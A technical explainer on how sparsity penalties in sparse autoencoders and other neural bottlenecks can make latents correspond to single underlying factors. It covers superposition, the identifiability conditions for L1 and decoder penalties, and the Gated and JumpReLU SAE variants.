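# Using sparsity penalties to make each latent dimension stand for one factor

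## What a sparse bottleneck is and what it is meant to do

A sparse bottleneck is a neural network layer that passes information through only a few active (nonzero) units for any one input, though it may contain thousands or even millions of units. Researchers impose this constraint because people can often interpret the resulting units. For example, one unit may be active on Arabic script and another on DNA sequences. The best-known use is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that describes the internal activity of a larger one. Researchers have since put the same constraint inside generative models, fine-tuning adapters (small trainable additions to a finished model), language models and robot policies.

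Each unit in such a layer is a latent, and the values of all the units for a given input make up a latent code. Training determines what each latent stands for. Researchers hope it will stand for a factor, an underlying property of the data or the behaviour, such as "the text is French" or "the model refuses". Much of the literature calls both latents and factors "features", which is unfortunate because the question is whether they match.

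### Why single units are hard to read

Ordinary units, or neurons, often don't correspond to any single factor. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Units like these are called polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one factor is called monosemantic.

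Part of the reason that units often don't stand for single factors is geometric. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that in some layers nothing sets the individual units apart. One example is a word embedding, the vector that represents a word inside a language model. If you multiply it by any invertible matrix and multiply the weights that follow by the inverse, the network computes exactly what it did before, although every unit now holds a different mixture of the original values. An activation function that acts on each unit separately does set the units apart, which makes factors somewhat more likely to line up with them, but often they still don't.

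Elhage and colleagues explain those cases with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more factors than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Using these directions lets the network represent many more factors, but one active factor then looks like slight activity in many others. This interference does little harm when factors are rarely active together, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of what remains.

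They trained a network to represent five factors in two dimensions and varied how often the factors were active. When all five were usually active, the network gave the two most important factors a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each factor was absent 80% of the time, it stored four factors in two pairs, with the factors in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon, so neither dimension stood for a single factor.

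This proves that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the result carries over to real networks. The dispute reopened in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic vision examples, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata also estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. It found that larger models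 need a smaller share of their neurons on each token (a word or piece of a word) but a greater number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

If neurons are as readable as this work suggests, there is less reason to train an SAE on them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. But these findings concern only neurons in the MLP blocks, where an activation function defines the units. The argument from geometry still applies to the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer of a language model.

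### The basic sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes a vector $x$ of activations from a finished model and tries to rebuild it from a sparse code $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the input by a weight matrix, adds biases, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so lets latents be exactly off. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_d$ is a decoder direction, the vector that one latent adds to the output when it is active. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

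$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. The penalty is meant to limit L0, the average number of nonzero latents per input. L0 can't be minimized directly by gradient descent because a count is flat everywhere except where it jumps, which leaves no slope to follow. The L1 sum has a slope, but it also pulls down latents that ought to be large, an effect called shrinkage. The network could also lower the L1 penalty without making the latents sparser, by making every latent tiny and every decoder direction long. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing the length of the decoder directions.

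As an example, suppose a model has two input dimensions and three latents. Its decoder directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses the same three vectors with no biases, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the input is $x$ = (2, 0).

- The encoder takes the dot product of the input with each arrow and gets 2, −1 and −1.
- ReLU turns this into the code (2, 0, 0).
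- The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), a perfect reconstruction.
- One latent is active and the absolute values sum to 2, so the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

The three arrows add up to zero, so the code (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild (2, 0) perfectly. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty separates them by giving (3, 1, 1) a loss of 0.5.

Suppose two factors are present at once, the first arrow at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. The input is then (1.5, 0.87), the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The second factor is missing from the code, and the squared error is 0.75. This is interference again, which is why the scheme depends on factors that seldom coincide, or on enough dimensions to keep their directions nearly perpendicular.

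### Why a wide layer can still be a bottleneck

A classic autoencoder compresses its input by passing it through a much narrower middle layer. An SAE's middle layer is usually wider than its input, so the constraint has to come from the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, a ReLU layer with twice as many latents as input dimensions could copy any input exactly, using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part.

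The bottleneck can have many latents as long as few are active on each input, because a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or image contains few, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, which in the largest SAE is less than one in 100,000. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

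Sparsity also makes the decomposition possible. A few hundred activations normally can't determine thousands of latent values, because infinitely many codes fit them. Work on compressed sensing shows that the true code can often be recovered if it is mostly zeros. Finding it exactly is computationally intractable in general, and an SAE's single encoder pass only approximates it. Bricken and colleagues saw some merit in this limitation, because a stronger algorithm might recover factors from the activations that the model itself cannot use.

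### From image patches to language models

The idea began in vision research. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) looked for a set of basic patterns that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. They minimised squared error plus a sparseness cost, and three cost functions, including the absolute value, gave similar results. The learned patterns were localised, oriented edges, much like those that drive simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. On artificial images assembled from known parts, the method recovered the parts. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) then examined codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, the arrangement that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) later adopted.

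Their procedure had to solve a small optimisation problem for every image, whereas an autoencoder computes the code in one pass through an encoder. Many early sparse autoencoders only kept each unit's average activity low over the dataset, which does not guarantee a sparse code for any particular input. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) fixed the number of active units directly by keeping the *k* largest and setting the rest to zero, a rule now called TopK. Their main goal was better classification rather than readable units, and their codes led to better classification than several rival methods on images of handwritten digits and toys.

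After the superposition paper, the goal became latents that people could interpret. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models. To score each latent, they had a language model describe it and then predict its activity on new text from the description alone. The latents scored well above neurons and above the directions found by the standard alternatives, principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in deeper layers and had nearly disappeared by the final one, either because SAEs work less well there or because the scoring does.

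Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model, focusing on an SAE that decomposed the layer's 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. A rater scored neurons and latents for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The rater was one of the paper's authors and scored 162 neurons and latents in total, but automated scoring also found the latents more interpretable. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's output preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction.

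### What changes when the penalty is borrowed

An SAE of this kind describes a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change, so a poor SAE gives a poor description but doesn't affect how the model works. When a bottleneck is used in an adapter or a robot policy, it is part of the computation. Later layers receive only what the active latents carry, unless another connection bypasses the bottleneck. The missing 21% is no longer a concern, because there is no separate original for the code to match, but the model loses whatever the bottleneck drops.

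A borrowed bottleneck may also be narrow. The usual argument for an SAE assumes enough latents to give every factor its own, so it doesn't apply when there are only a few dozen. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reworks the toy model with equally important factors and shows that their directions can all stay perpendicular only if the model represents no more factors than it has units. When there are more factors than units, either some directions overlap or some factors go unrepresented.

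The largest change is in the training signal. An SAE learns to reconstruct its input, whereas a bottleneck inside a model may learn from a task loss, such as the error in predicting the next word. Bricken and colleagues give a small example in which a task loss favors a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. A single neuron is either on or off, and exactly one of four equally common factors, A to D, is present at a time. Each factor determines a different next word. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct word. If the neuron fires on A alone, *p* is 1 when A is present and ⅓ otherwise, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on either A or B, *p* is always ½, so the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69.

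They also trained language models with activations so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. Squared error does not necessarily create the same preference, which is one reason SAEs avoid the problem. The example depends on having too few neurons, since four, one per factor, would bring the loss to zero. But a model of real text always has too few units in this sense, and a narrow bottleneck has even fewer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) mentions a proposal for an intermediate design, which trains SAEs on how much they change the model's output instead of on reconstruction.

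Training a bottleneck on a task loss also removes one way to check what a latent represents. An SAE's training loss doesn't depend on how its latents affect the model's output, so when a latent that fires on Arabic script also promotes Arabic words, that is independent evidence that it represents Arabic. In a bottleneck trained on the task, the loss has already shaped those effects, so they aren't independent evidence.

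Hopes for sparse bottlenecks rest on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that each latent has a single meaning, so it is active when its factor is present and silent otherwise. The second is that each latent controls a single behaviour, so changing its value changes that behaviour and little else. Either claim can hold without the other. An SAE latent could track a regularity in the text that the model doesn't use. Conversely, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that activates on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

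Even the Arabic-script latent, one of the clearest cases on record, supports some of the claims better than others. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and setting the latent to zero makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues also found several other latents that respond to Arabic script, so the model's handling of Arabic does not depend on this latent alone.

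## Deciding whether sparsity can single out the factors

A latent can have a single meaning only if training favours the true factors over other ways of dividing up the same information, and often it doesn't. Factors are identifiable when the data determine them up to reordering and rescaling. When they aren't identifiable, more data and longer training don't help, and two runs can end with different latents and the same loss. Sparsity makes factors identifiable under certain conditions, which are worth checking before tuning a penalty.

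### Why rotated latents fit equally well

In an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer and no activation function, the encoder is a matrix $A$, the decoder is a matrix $B$, and training minimises $\|x - BAx\|^2$. As with a word embedding, the next layer, here the decoder, can undo any invertible matrix $R$ applied to the latents, so the encoder $RA$ and the decoder $BR^{-1}$ fit equally well. $R$ can be a rotation, which blends the latents. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) illustrates this with three latents that describe the direction, skin brightness and hair length of a face in a picture. After one rotation, the first latent is 0.75 times the direction plus 0.25 times the brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length. The rotated code keeps all the information, but none of its latents has a readable meaning. LoRA, a common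 type of fine-tuning adapter, has the same freedom because it also multiplies two matrices with nothing in between.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder that can also generate new data, adds noise to this scheme. Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent, and training draws the code at random from the distribution they define. A second loss term pulls the codes towards a prior, a fixed distribution that is normally the standard Gaussian. This Gaussian is rotationally symmetric, meaning it looks the same from every direction. Rolínek and colleagues prove that with any such prior, the idealised VAE loss stays the same if the encoder rotates the code and the decoder rotates it back.

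In practice VAEs do settle on particular axes, because their encoders usually add noise to each latent independently, which breaks the symmetry. This choice keeps the computation simple, and its effect on the axes was probably unintended. Near a given input, the decoder acts like a matrix $J$, its Jacobian, whose column $J_j$ is the change in the output per unit change in latent $j$. Noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$ in each latent therefore adds about $\sum_j \sigma_j^2 \|J_j\|^2$ to the reconstruction error. For a given value of the prior term, the product of the $\sigma_j$ is fixed, so the smallest possible error depends on the product of the column lengths. Among all rotations of the code, that product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. The resulting axes resemble those of principal component analysis (PCA), which picks perpendicular directions in order of variance.

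Axes chosen by variance need not be meaningful. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization* (Rhodes and Lee, 2021) points out that when two directions have equal variance, variance no longer favors particular axes. Any two perpendicular axes in the plane spanned by those directions then satisfy the criterion equally well.

### How an L1 penalty breaks the tie

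Rotating a code preserves its length but changes the sum of its absolute values, so an L1 penalty can distinguish between rotations. Suppose that two independent factors, $a$ and $b$, each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Two latents, which may be negative, have to carry them. On the true axes the latents equal $a$ and $b$. On axes turned by 45 degrees they equal $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Both codes reconstruct the data perfectly, at different L1 costs:

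| Factors that are on | Probability | Cost on the true axes | Cost on the turned axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one | $2p(1-p)$ | 1 | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Both | $p^2$ | 2 | $\sqrt{2}$ |

The expected penalty is $2p$ on the true axes and $\sqrt{2}(2p - p^2)$ on the rotated axes, which mix the factors. It is lower on the true axes only when $p$ is below $2 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.586. At $p = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.20 on the true axes and 0.27 on the rotated ones. At $p = 0.8$, it is 1.60 on the true axes and 1.36 on the rotated ones. Minimising the penalty selects the axes that make the data sparsest, and those are the true axes only if the factors themselves are sparse. Counting active latents instead of adding up their values moves the crossover only slightly, to ⅔.

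Correlation can cause the same problem even when factors are rare. Suppose each factor is on for 10% of inputs, and both are on for 8%. The penalty for the true axes is still 0.20, but the penalty for the rotated axes is now only 0.17.

The sum above also ignores the constant vector that an SAE's decoder adds to its output. If training can choose this constant freely, a latent can represent a common factor by activating when the factor is absent. At $p$ = 0.8, the true axes then have the lower penalty again, 0.40 compared with 0.51 for the turned axes. The turned axes now have the lower penalty when $p$ is between about 0.35 and 0.65, so sparsity favors the true axes when each factor is usually present or usually absent.

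ReLU latents can't be negative, which rules out this rotation. But a wide SAE can still lower the sparsity penalty by adding a latent for the pair of factors. When both factors are on, that latent adds $\sqrt{2}$ to the penalty, while two separate latents would add 2. Similar reductions contribute to feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs.

### Penalising the decoder instead of the code

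Some factors are never off, such as the direction a face points in a photograph or the angle of a robot arm's joint. A penalty on the code is of little use for these factors, but a penalty on the decoder may work, because it assumes instead that each factor affects only a small part of the output, however often it varies. If $a$ and $b$ from the example each drive one output, the true decoder has two entries of 1, while the turned decoder has four entries of size 0.71. An L1 penalty on the decoder is therefore 2 for the true decoder and 2.83 for the turned one, whatever the value of $p$.

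Rhodes and Lee put a sparsity penalty on the Jacobian of a VAE's decoder, so that a small change in one latent should change few pixels. Making the network's weights sparse would not ensure this, because the product of several sparse matrices can be dense. They tested the penalty on images of three identical black dots, where the factors are the dots' six coordinates. Because the dots are interchangeable, their variances are equal and an ordinary VAE can't use variance to separate them. With the penalty, individual latents moved individual dots.

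Rhodes and Lee found that the penalty helped latents match factors only locally. They measured the match among images whose coordinates all lay close to a random centre. Within a radius of 1% of each coordinate's range, the penalised model scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, but over the full range their scores were indistinguishable. A latent may follow one dot in one part of the data and a different dot elsewhere. The penalty is also unlikely to help when all the factors affect the same patch of the image, as in pictures of a single robot arm.

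Rhodes and Lee report experiments but do not prove identifiability. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) prove such results for related conditions in *Mechanistic Independence*. Under the strictest condition, each factor changes a separate set of pixels. A looser condition lets the sets overlap, as they do with shadows and partly hidden objects, as long as no set contains another. It also requires the learned decoder to be at least as sparse as the true one and to satisfy a further technical condition. Neither condition requires the factors to be statistically independent.

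Matthes and colleagues also prove that a local match extends to the whole space if, roughly speaking, the factors can range freely and any small change in them changes the output. The three dots fail the second requirement, because two dots that almost coincide can swap places without changing the picture. This may partly explain why the Jacobian penalty only worked locally.

A different guarantee covers data in which each output measures the same thing in every example, such as the count of a particular word or the activity of a particular gene. Pixels don't qualify, because the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) gives each output $j$ a mask $w_j$ with one entry per latent. The decoder computes that output from $w_j \odot z$, the entry-by-entry product of the mask and the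 code. A prior on the masks pushes most entries almost to zero and leaves the others free to be large. This model, called the sparse VAE, can use a nonlinear decoder, but it needs a separate decoder pass for each output, which takes a lot of compute.

The proof depends on anchors, which are outputs that respond to a single factor. In text, an anchor would be a word that belongs to only one topic. If every factor has at least two anchors that respond to it in the same way, the latents match the factors up to reordering and a separate transformation of each. The researcher needn't know which outputs are anchors, although detecting them from the data requires further assumptions. The factors may be correlated. In a simulation with seven outputs and two factors correlated at 0.6, the sparse VAE with five latents switched off three and recovered both factors. An ordinary VAE recovered one factor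 fairly well and missed the other. The theorem assumes infinite data and doesn't guarantee that training will reach the right solution.

### Penalising the links between latents and their causes

Videos and robot logs also contain evidence about what makes each factor change. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, in which a remote control steers the robot. The tree's position depends only on its own past. The robot's position depends on its own past, on the control and, if it hits the tree, on the tree. The ball's position depends on its own past and on the other two objects, but not directly on the control. If two latents each blended the tree with the robot, both would depend on the control, even though the control directly affects only the robot. Blending factors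 therefore tends to add dependencies.

Their method trains a VAE together with a grid of on-off switches, one for each possible link from an earlier latent or an action to a later latent, and penalises the number of switches that are on. Only these links have to be sparse, so the code can be dense and every factor can affect every pixel.

The guarantee depends on several conditions. The factors must be recoverable from the image, so none can be completely hidden. They can't influence one another within a single time step, and their dynamics must be varied enough for each link to have a detectable effect. The learned model must fit the data perfectly with no more links than the real process has. The pattern of links must also distinguish every factor from the others, which it does if each factor influences its own next value and no pair of factors has links in both directions. Two balls that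 can bounce off each other don't meet this sufficient condition, but the theorem still applies if each ball also has an action that moves it alone.

In simulations with ten factors, a linear regression could predict the factors well from the latents that most rival methods produced, but single latents didn't match single factors. The right amount of link penalty reduced this rotation problem. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) removes the earlier restriction on the shape of the probability distributions and allows any pattern of links between time steps. Some factors may then stay mixed, and the theory predicts which ones from the pattern. Both papers use synthetic data in their experiments, so how often real scenes meet the conditions is still unknown.

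### What theory guarantees for sparse autoencoders

An SAE penalises the code, so its guarantees depend on how rare the factors are. The theory also assumes the factors are additive, meaning the activations are a sum of factor directions, each multiplied by that factor's strength. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works out an optimal SAE for directions arranged in opposite pairs or polygons, like those in toy models of superposition. The code of this SAE can be wrong even though its encoder uses exactly the true directions.

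In one example from Cui and colleagues, three factors have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two nearly cancel because they point in opposite directions. The resulting code is (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the second factor, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, which is the weakest, and the third disappears. No encoder could recover the true strengths, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce identical activations. Cui and colleagues leave the L1 penalty out of their analysis, so the error comes from interference between the factors.

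They prove full recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input contains at most one factor. If there are exactly as many latents as factors, full recovery is also the only optimal solution. For less sparse factors, they propose giving more weight to the reconstruction of the less polysemantic dimensions. On the small language model Pythia-160M, this raised the average automated interpretability score from about 76% to 80%. That score only tests descriptions of the latents, so the gain doesn't establish that the latents are closer to the true factors.

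Real inputs usually contain several factors at once. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that factors are identifiable in this case too, except that one factor may split into several. The proof requires that each input contain only a small, fixed number of factors, that those present be reasonably strong on average, and that the factors' directions be nearly perpendicular.

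The hardest condition to meet limits how often factors occur together. Of the inputs that contain one factor, the share that also contain any given other factor must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of factors. For 10,000 factors the limit is 1%. Every pair must meet it, and natural language easily breaks it. For example, text with French accents is French far more than 1% of the time. In a simulation with 256 factors, where the limit is about 6%, recovery of the factors fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit.

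Chen and colleagues also prove that a training method called bias adaptation finds the factors. The method replaces the L1 penalty with a target for how often each latent should be active. It lowers a latent's bias if the latent is active too often and raises it if the latent is almost never active. The proof covers a simplified version with random factor directions, fixed biases, a smoothed ReLU and outputs so small that the latents don't affect one another's training.

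The proof is also a poor guide to how many latents are needed. With three equally strong factors per input and a target of 1%, the formula gives roughly a million latents per factor, whereas three or fewer per factor sufficed in some of the simulations. The proof's requirement that factors be about equally common seems more relevant to practice. When half of the simulated factors appeared less than 0.3 times as often as the other half, training with a single target recovered far fewer of the rare ones. Dividing the latents into groups with different targets helped.

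### When a perfect reconstruction recovers nothing

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering a single true factor. They approximate the loss by assuming that factors appear one at a time, which ought to be the easiest case. Zero error then requires only that the SAE reconstruct each factor's direction exactly, and many different solutions do this when there are more latents than factors.

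An SAE can reconstruct its inputs exactly even when none of its latents points along a factor. For example, two factors could lie along the axes of a plane while the SAE's four latents point both ways along the two diagonals, so that every latent is at least 45 degrees away from both factors. When the first factor appears alone at strength 1, two latents are active at 0.71 each, and their contributions add up to exactly the right vector. The second factor is reconstructed the same way.

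The analysis by Tang and colleagues also leaves out the L1 penalty, which would be 1.41 for this code and 1 for the true code. Sparse training might therefore still recover the factors, but a low reconstruction error is no evidence that it has. The uniqueness result of Cui and colleagues doesn't remove this problem, because it requires the number of latents to equal the number of factors, and the number of factors is unknown for a real model.

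Training can also get stuck at a suboptimal solution. In another example from Tang and colleagues, two factors again lie on the axes, and the SAE has two latents, of which only one may be active at a time. The first latent responds to both factors and always outputs (½, ½), while the second is dead. Each factor leaves a squared error of ½, for a total loss of 1, although one latent per factor would bring it to 0. No small change to the weights helps, because the first latent stays stronger and the second therefore stays inactive. Tang and colleagues prove that similar traps exist for a large class of arrangements in which latents respond to several factors. Better training can address this problem, unlike a failure of identifiability. For instance, when they restarted dead latents while training an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower.

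To measure recovery directly, they built artificial activations from 1,000 known factors in 768 dimensions. Each factor was active 1% of the time, so about ten were active at once. They trained SAEs with 16,000 latents and counted a factor as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity with it above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the factors. This is encouraging, because ten simultaneous factors are far from the limit in which Cui and colleagues prove recovery. But fitting 1,000 factors into 768 dimensions takes only mild superposition, and language models may have many more factors per dimension.

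The ReLU SAE, the type usually trained with an L1 penalty, recovered none of the factors. Its average best match was 0.205, while 16,000 random directions would score about 0.15. A result so close to chance suggests the training went wrong, so it is weak evidence against L1 penalties in general.

Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring as a remedy, which supplies part of the answer in advance. An extra loss term pulls some latents towards known directions, called anchors, such as the average activation for a labelled class. These anchors differ from the single-factor outputs in the sparse VAE. On the artificial data, anchoring raised the TopK SAE's recovery of the remaining factors from 84.9% to 87.6%, but the ReLU SAE's recovery stayed at zero.

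The gain looked larger on real image embeddings from the vision model CLIP, where class averages stood in for the unknown true factors. With 30 of these averages as anchors, the TopK SAE's average best match rose from 0.52 to 0.85. But class averages tend to resemble one another, so latents pulled towards 30 of them may match the others better without having found any new factor.

### Questions to ask of the data

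A few hundred labelled examples are enough to estimate roughly how often each common factor is on, and so whether it is sparse. A penalty on the code suits factors that are on for a few percent of inputs, but not those that are on for about 50%, or quantities that are always present, such as a joint angle or the brightness of a scene. For these, it is better to penalize the decoder or the links to causes, if either is likely to be sparse. It also helps to compare how often different factors are on, since the model may fail to recover the rarest even when it recovers the others.

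Additivity matters mainly for SAEs and other bottlenecks with a linear decoder. It matters less for the sparse VAE and the link penalty, which both allow nonlinear decoders. A test for two factors compares the average activations over four groups of inputs: those that contain neither factor, only the first, only the second, and both. If the factors are additive, the "both" average plus the "neither" average should equal the sum of the other two. A large gap means that the factors interact, as when one object hides another. A linear decoder then has to use extra latents for the combination or leave an error.

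Correlation is easy to underestimate because overall frequencies don't reveal it. The useful figure is the share of inputs containing factor A that also contain factor B. In the two-factor example, the blend has the lower penalty once both factors are on in more than about 41% of the inputs that contain either. Chen and colleagues' limit is far lower for large numbers of factors, but it is a condition for a proof, and the method isn't known to fail beyond it. If two factors almost always occur together in the training data, it's better to collect examples that contain only one of them than to adjust the penalty.

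The last question is whether each factor is one-dimensional. A dot's position is described by two numbers, and both coordinates affect many of the same pixels. Under the strictest condition of Matthes and colleagues, the position counts as a single two-dimensional factor. Their theorem guarantees a block of two latents for each dot, but either latent may hold any mixture of the horizontal and vertical position. For a factor like this, the block is the unit to interpret, and a label given to one of its latents may no longer fit after retraining.

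## Choosing the penalty

Most sparsity penalties now in use began as attempts to fix L1. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but L1 penalizes how large their activations are, and that mismatch causes most of its faults.

### How L1 shrinks latents

Suppose an input contains one factor at strength $s$, and one latent has a decoder direction of length 1 that points exactly along that factor. If the latent takes the value $z$, the loss is $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$. The slope of this loss is zero at $z = s - \lambda/2$. Since a ReLU latent can't be negative, the best value is

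$$z = \max(s - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.4, the SAE records a strength of 1.0 as 0.8 and a strength of 0.2 as 0. Recording 1.0 accurately would give a loss of 0.40, whereas recording it as 0.8 gives 0.36 (0.04 from squared error and 0.32 from the penalty). One latent is active either way, so this distortion doesn't make the code sparser. The penalty lowers every active latent by the same amount, so weaker factors lose a larger share of their strength. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.1.

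Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, blame this effect for part of the gap between SAE reconstructions and real activations. They cite a case from Cunningham and colleagues, in which replacing one layer's activations in a small language model with the SAE's output raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty.)

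*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a way to detect shrinkage in a trained SAE. The test keeps the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searches for the activation values that best reconstruct the input. These values were higher on average than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs trained with L1, but not in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

### The scaling loophole

If training divides every latent by ten and multiplies every decoder direction by ten, the reconstruction and L0 stay the same, but the L1 penalty falls to a tenth of its value. In the example, the latent drops from 0.8 to 0.08 and its penalty from 0.32 to 0.032. Repeating the step brings the penalty as close to zero as desired.

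The usual cure, giving every decoder direction a length of 1, also turns a squared penalty on the decoder weights into a constant, which matters for weight penalties meant to improve steering. Templeton and colleagues instead weight each latent by the length of its decoder direction $d_i$:

$$\lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\|$$

A latent of 0.08 with a direction of length 10 now receives the same penalty as a latent of 0.8 with a direction of length 1. Neither fix removes shrinkage. A bottleneck inside a larger model needs a similar constraint if the next layer can scale up its weights, because training can then lower the penalty by shrinking the latents.

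### Gated SAEs

The encoder of an SAE decides which latents are active and also estimates their values. Only the decision needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore compute the two separately:

$$g = W_g(x - b_d) + b_g, \qquad m = W_m(x - b_d) + b_m$$

$$z = \mathbf{1}[g > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(m)$$

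The term $\mathbf{1}[g > 0]$ is 1 for each latent whose gate value is positive and 0 for the others. The two matrices share their directions and differ only in scale, which keeps the number of extra parameters small. The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of $g$, so it no longer pulls down the recorded values. The step function passes no gradient back to the gates, so the penalty alone would close them all. A second reconstruction term prevents this by training the gate values to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder.

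"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compares Gated SAEs with L1 SAEs on three language models. The L1 SAEs had 50% more latents, to make up for the extra compute that each Gated SAE training step takes. The Gated SAEs reconstructed the activations better at any given L0, and at many sites they needed only half as many active latents for the same fidelity. They also showed essentially no shrinkage.

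However, removing shrinkage explains little of this gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an ordinary L1 SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap remained. L1 also seems to produce worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling afterwards cannot fix.

Better reconstruction didn't clearly make the latents easier to interpret. Raters judged 342 latents, usually without knowing which type of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable), Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

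### JumpReLU and a penalty on the count

A Gated SAE still relies on L1 to choose the active latents. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, do without L1 altogether. Each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, and the penalty applies to the number of active latents, written $\|z\|_0$. If $u_i$ is the pre-activation, the encoder's output before the activation function, then

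$$z_i = u_i \ \text{ if } u_i > \theta_i, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

In the one-factor example, keeping the latent at its full value adds $\lambda$ to the loss and dropping it adds $s^2$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. At $\lambda$ = 0.04, the threshold is 0.2, the same as with L1 at $\lambda$ = 0.4, but a strength of 1.0 now stays at 1.0 instead of shrinking.

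The thresholds are hard to train because the loss for a single input has no slope with respect to them. The average loss over many inputs does have a slope, because a small increase in a threshold switches off the latent on the few inputs where it was only just active. *Jumping Ahead* estimates this slope from the inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold. Narrowing the window makes the estimate less biased but noisier.

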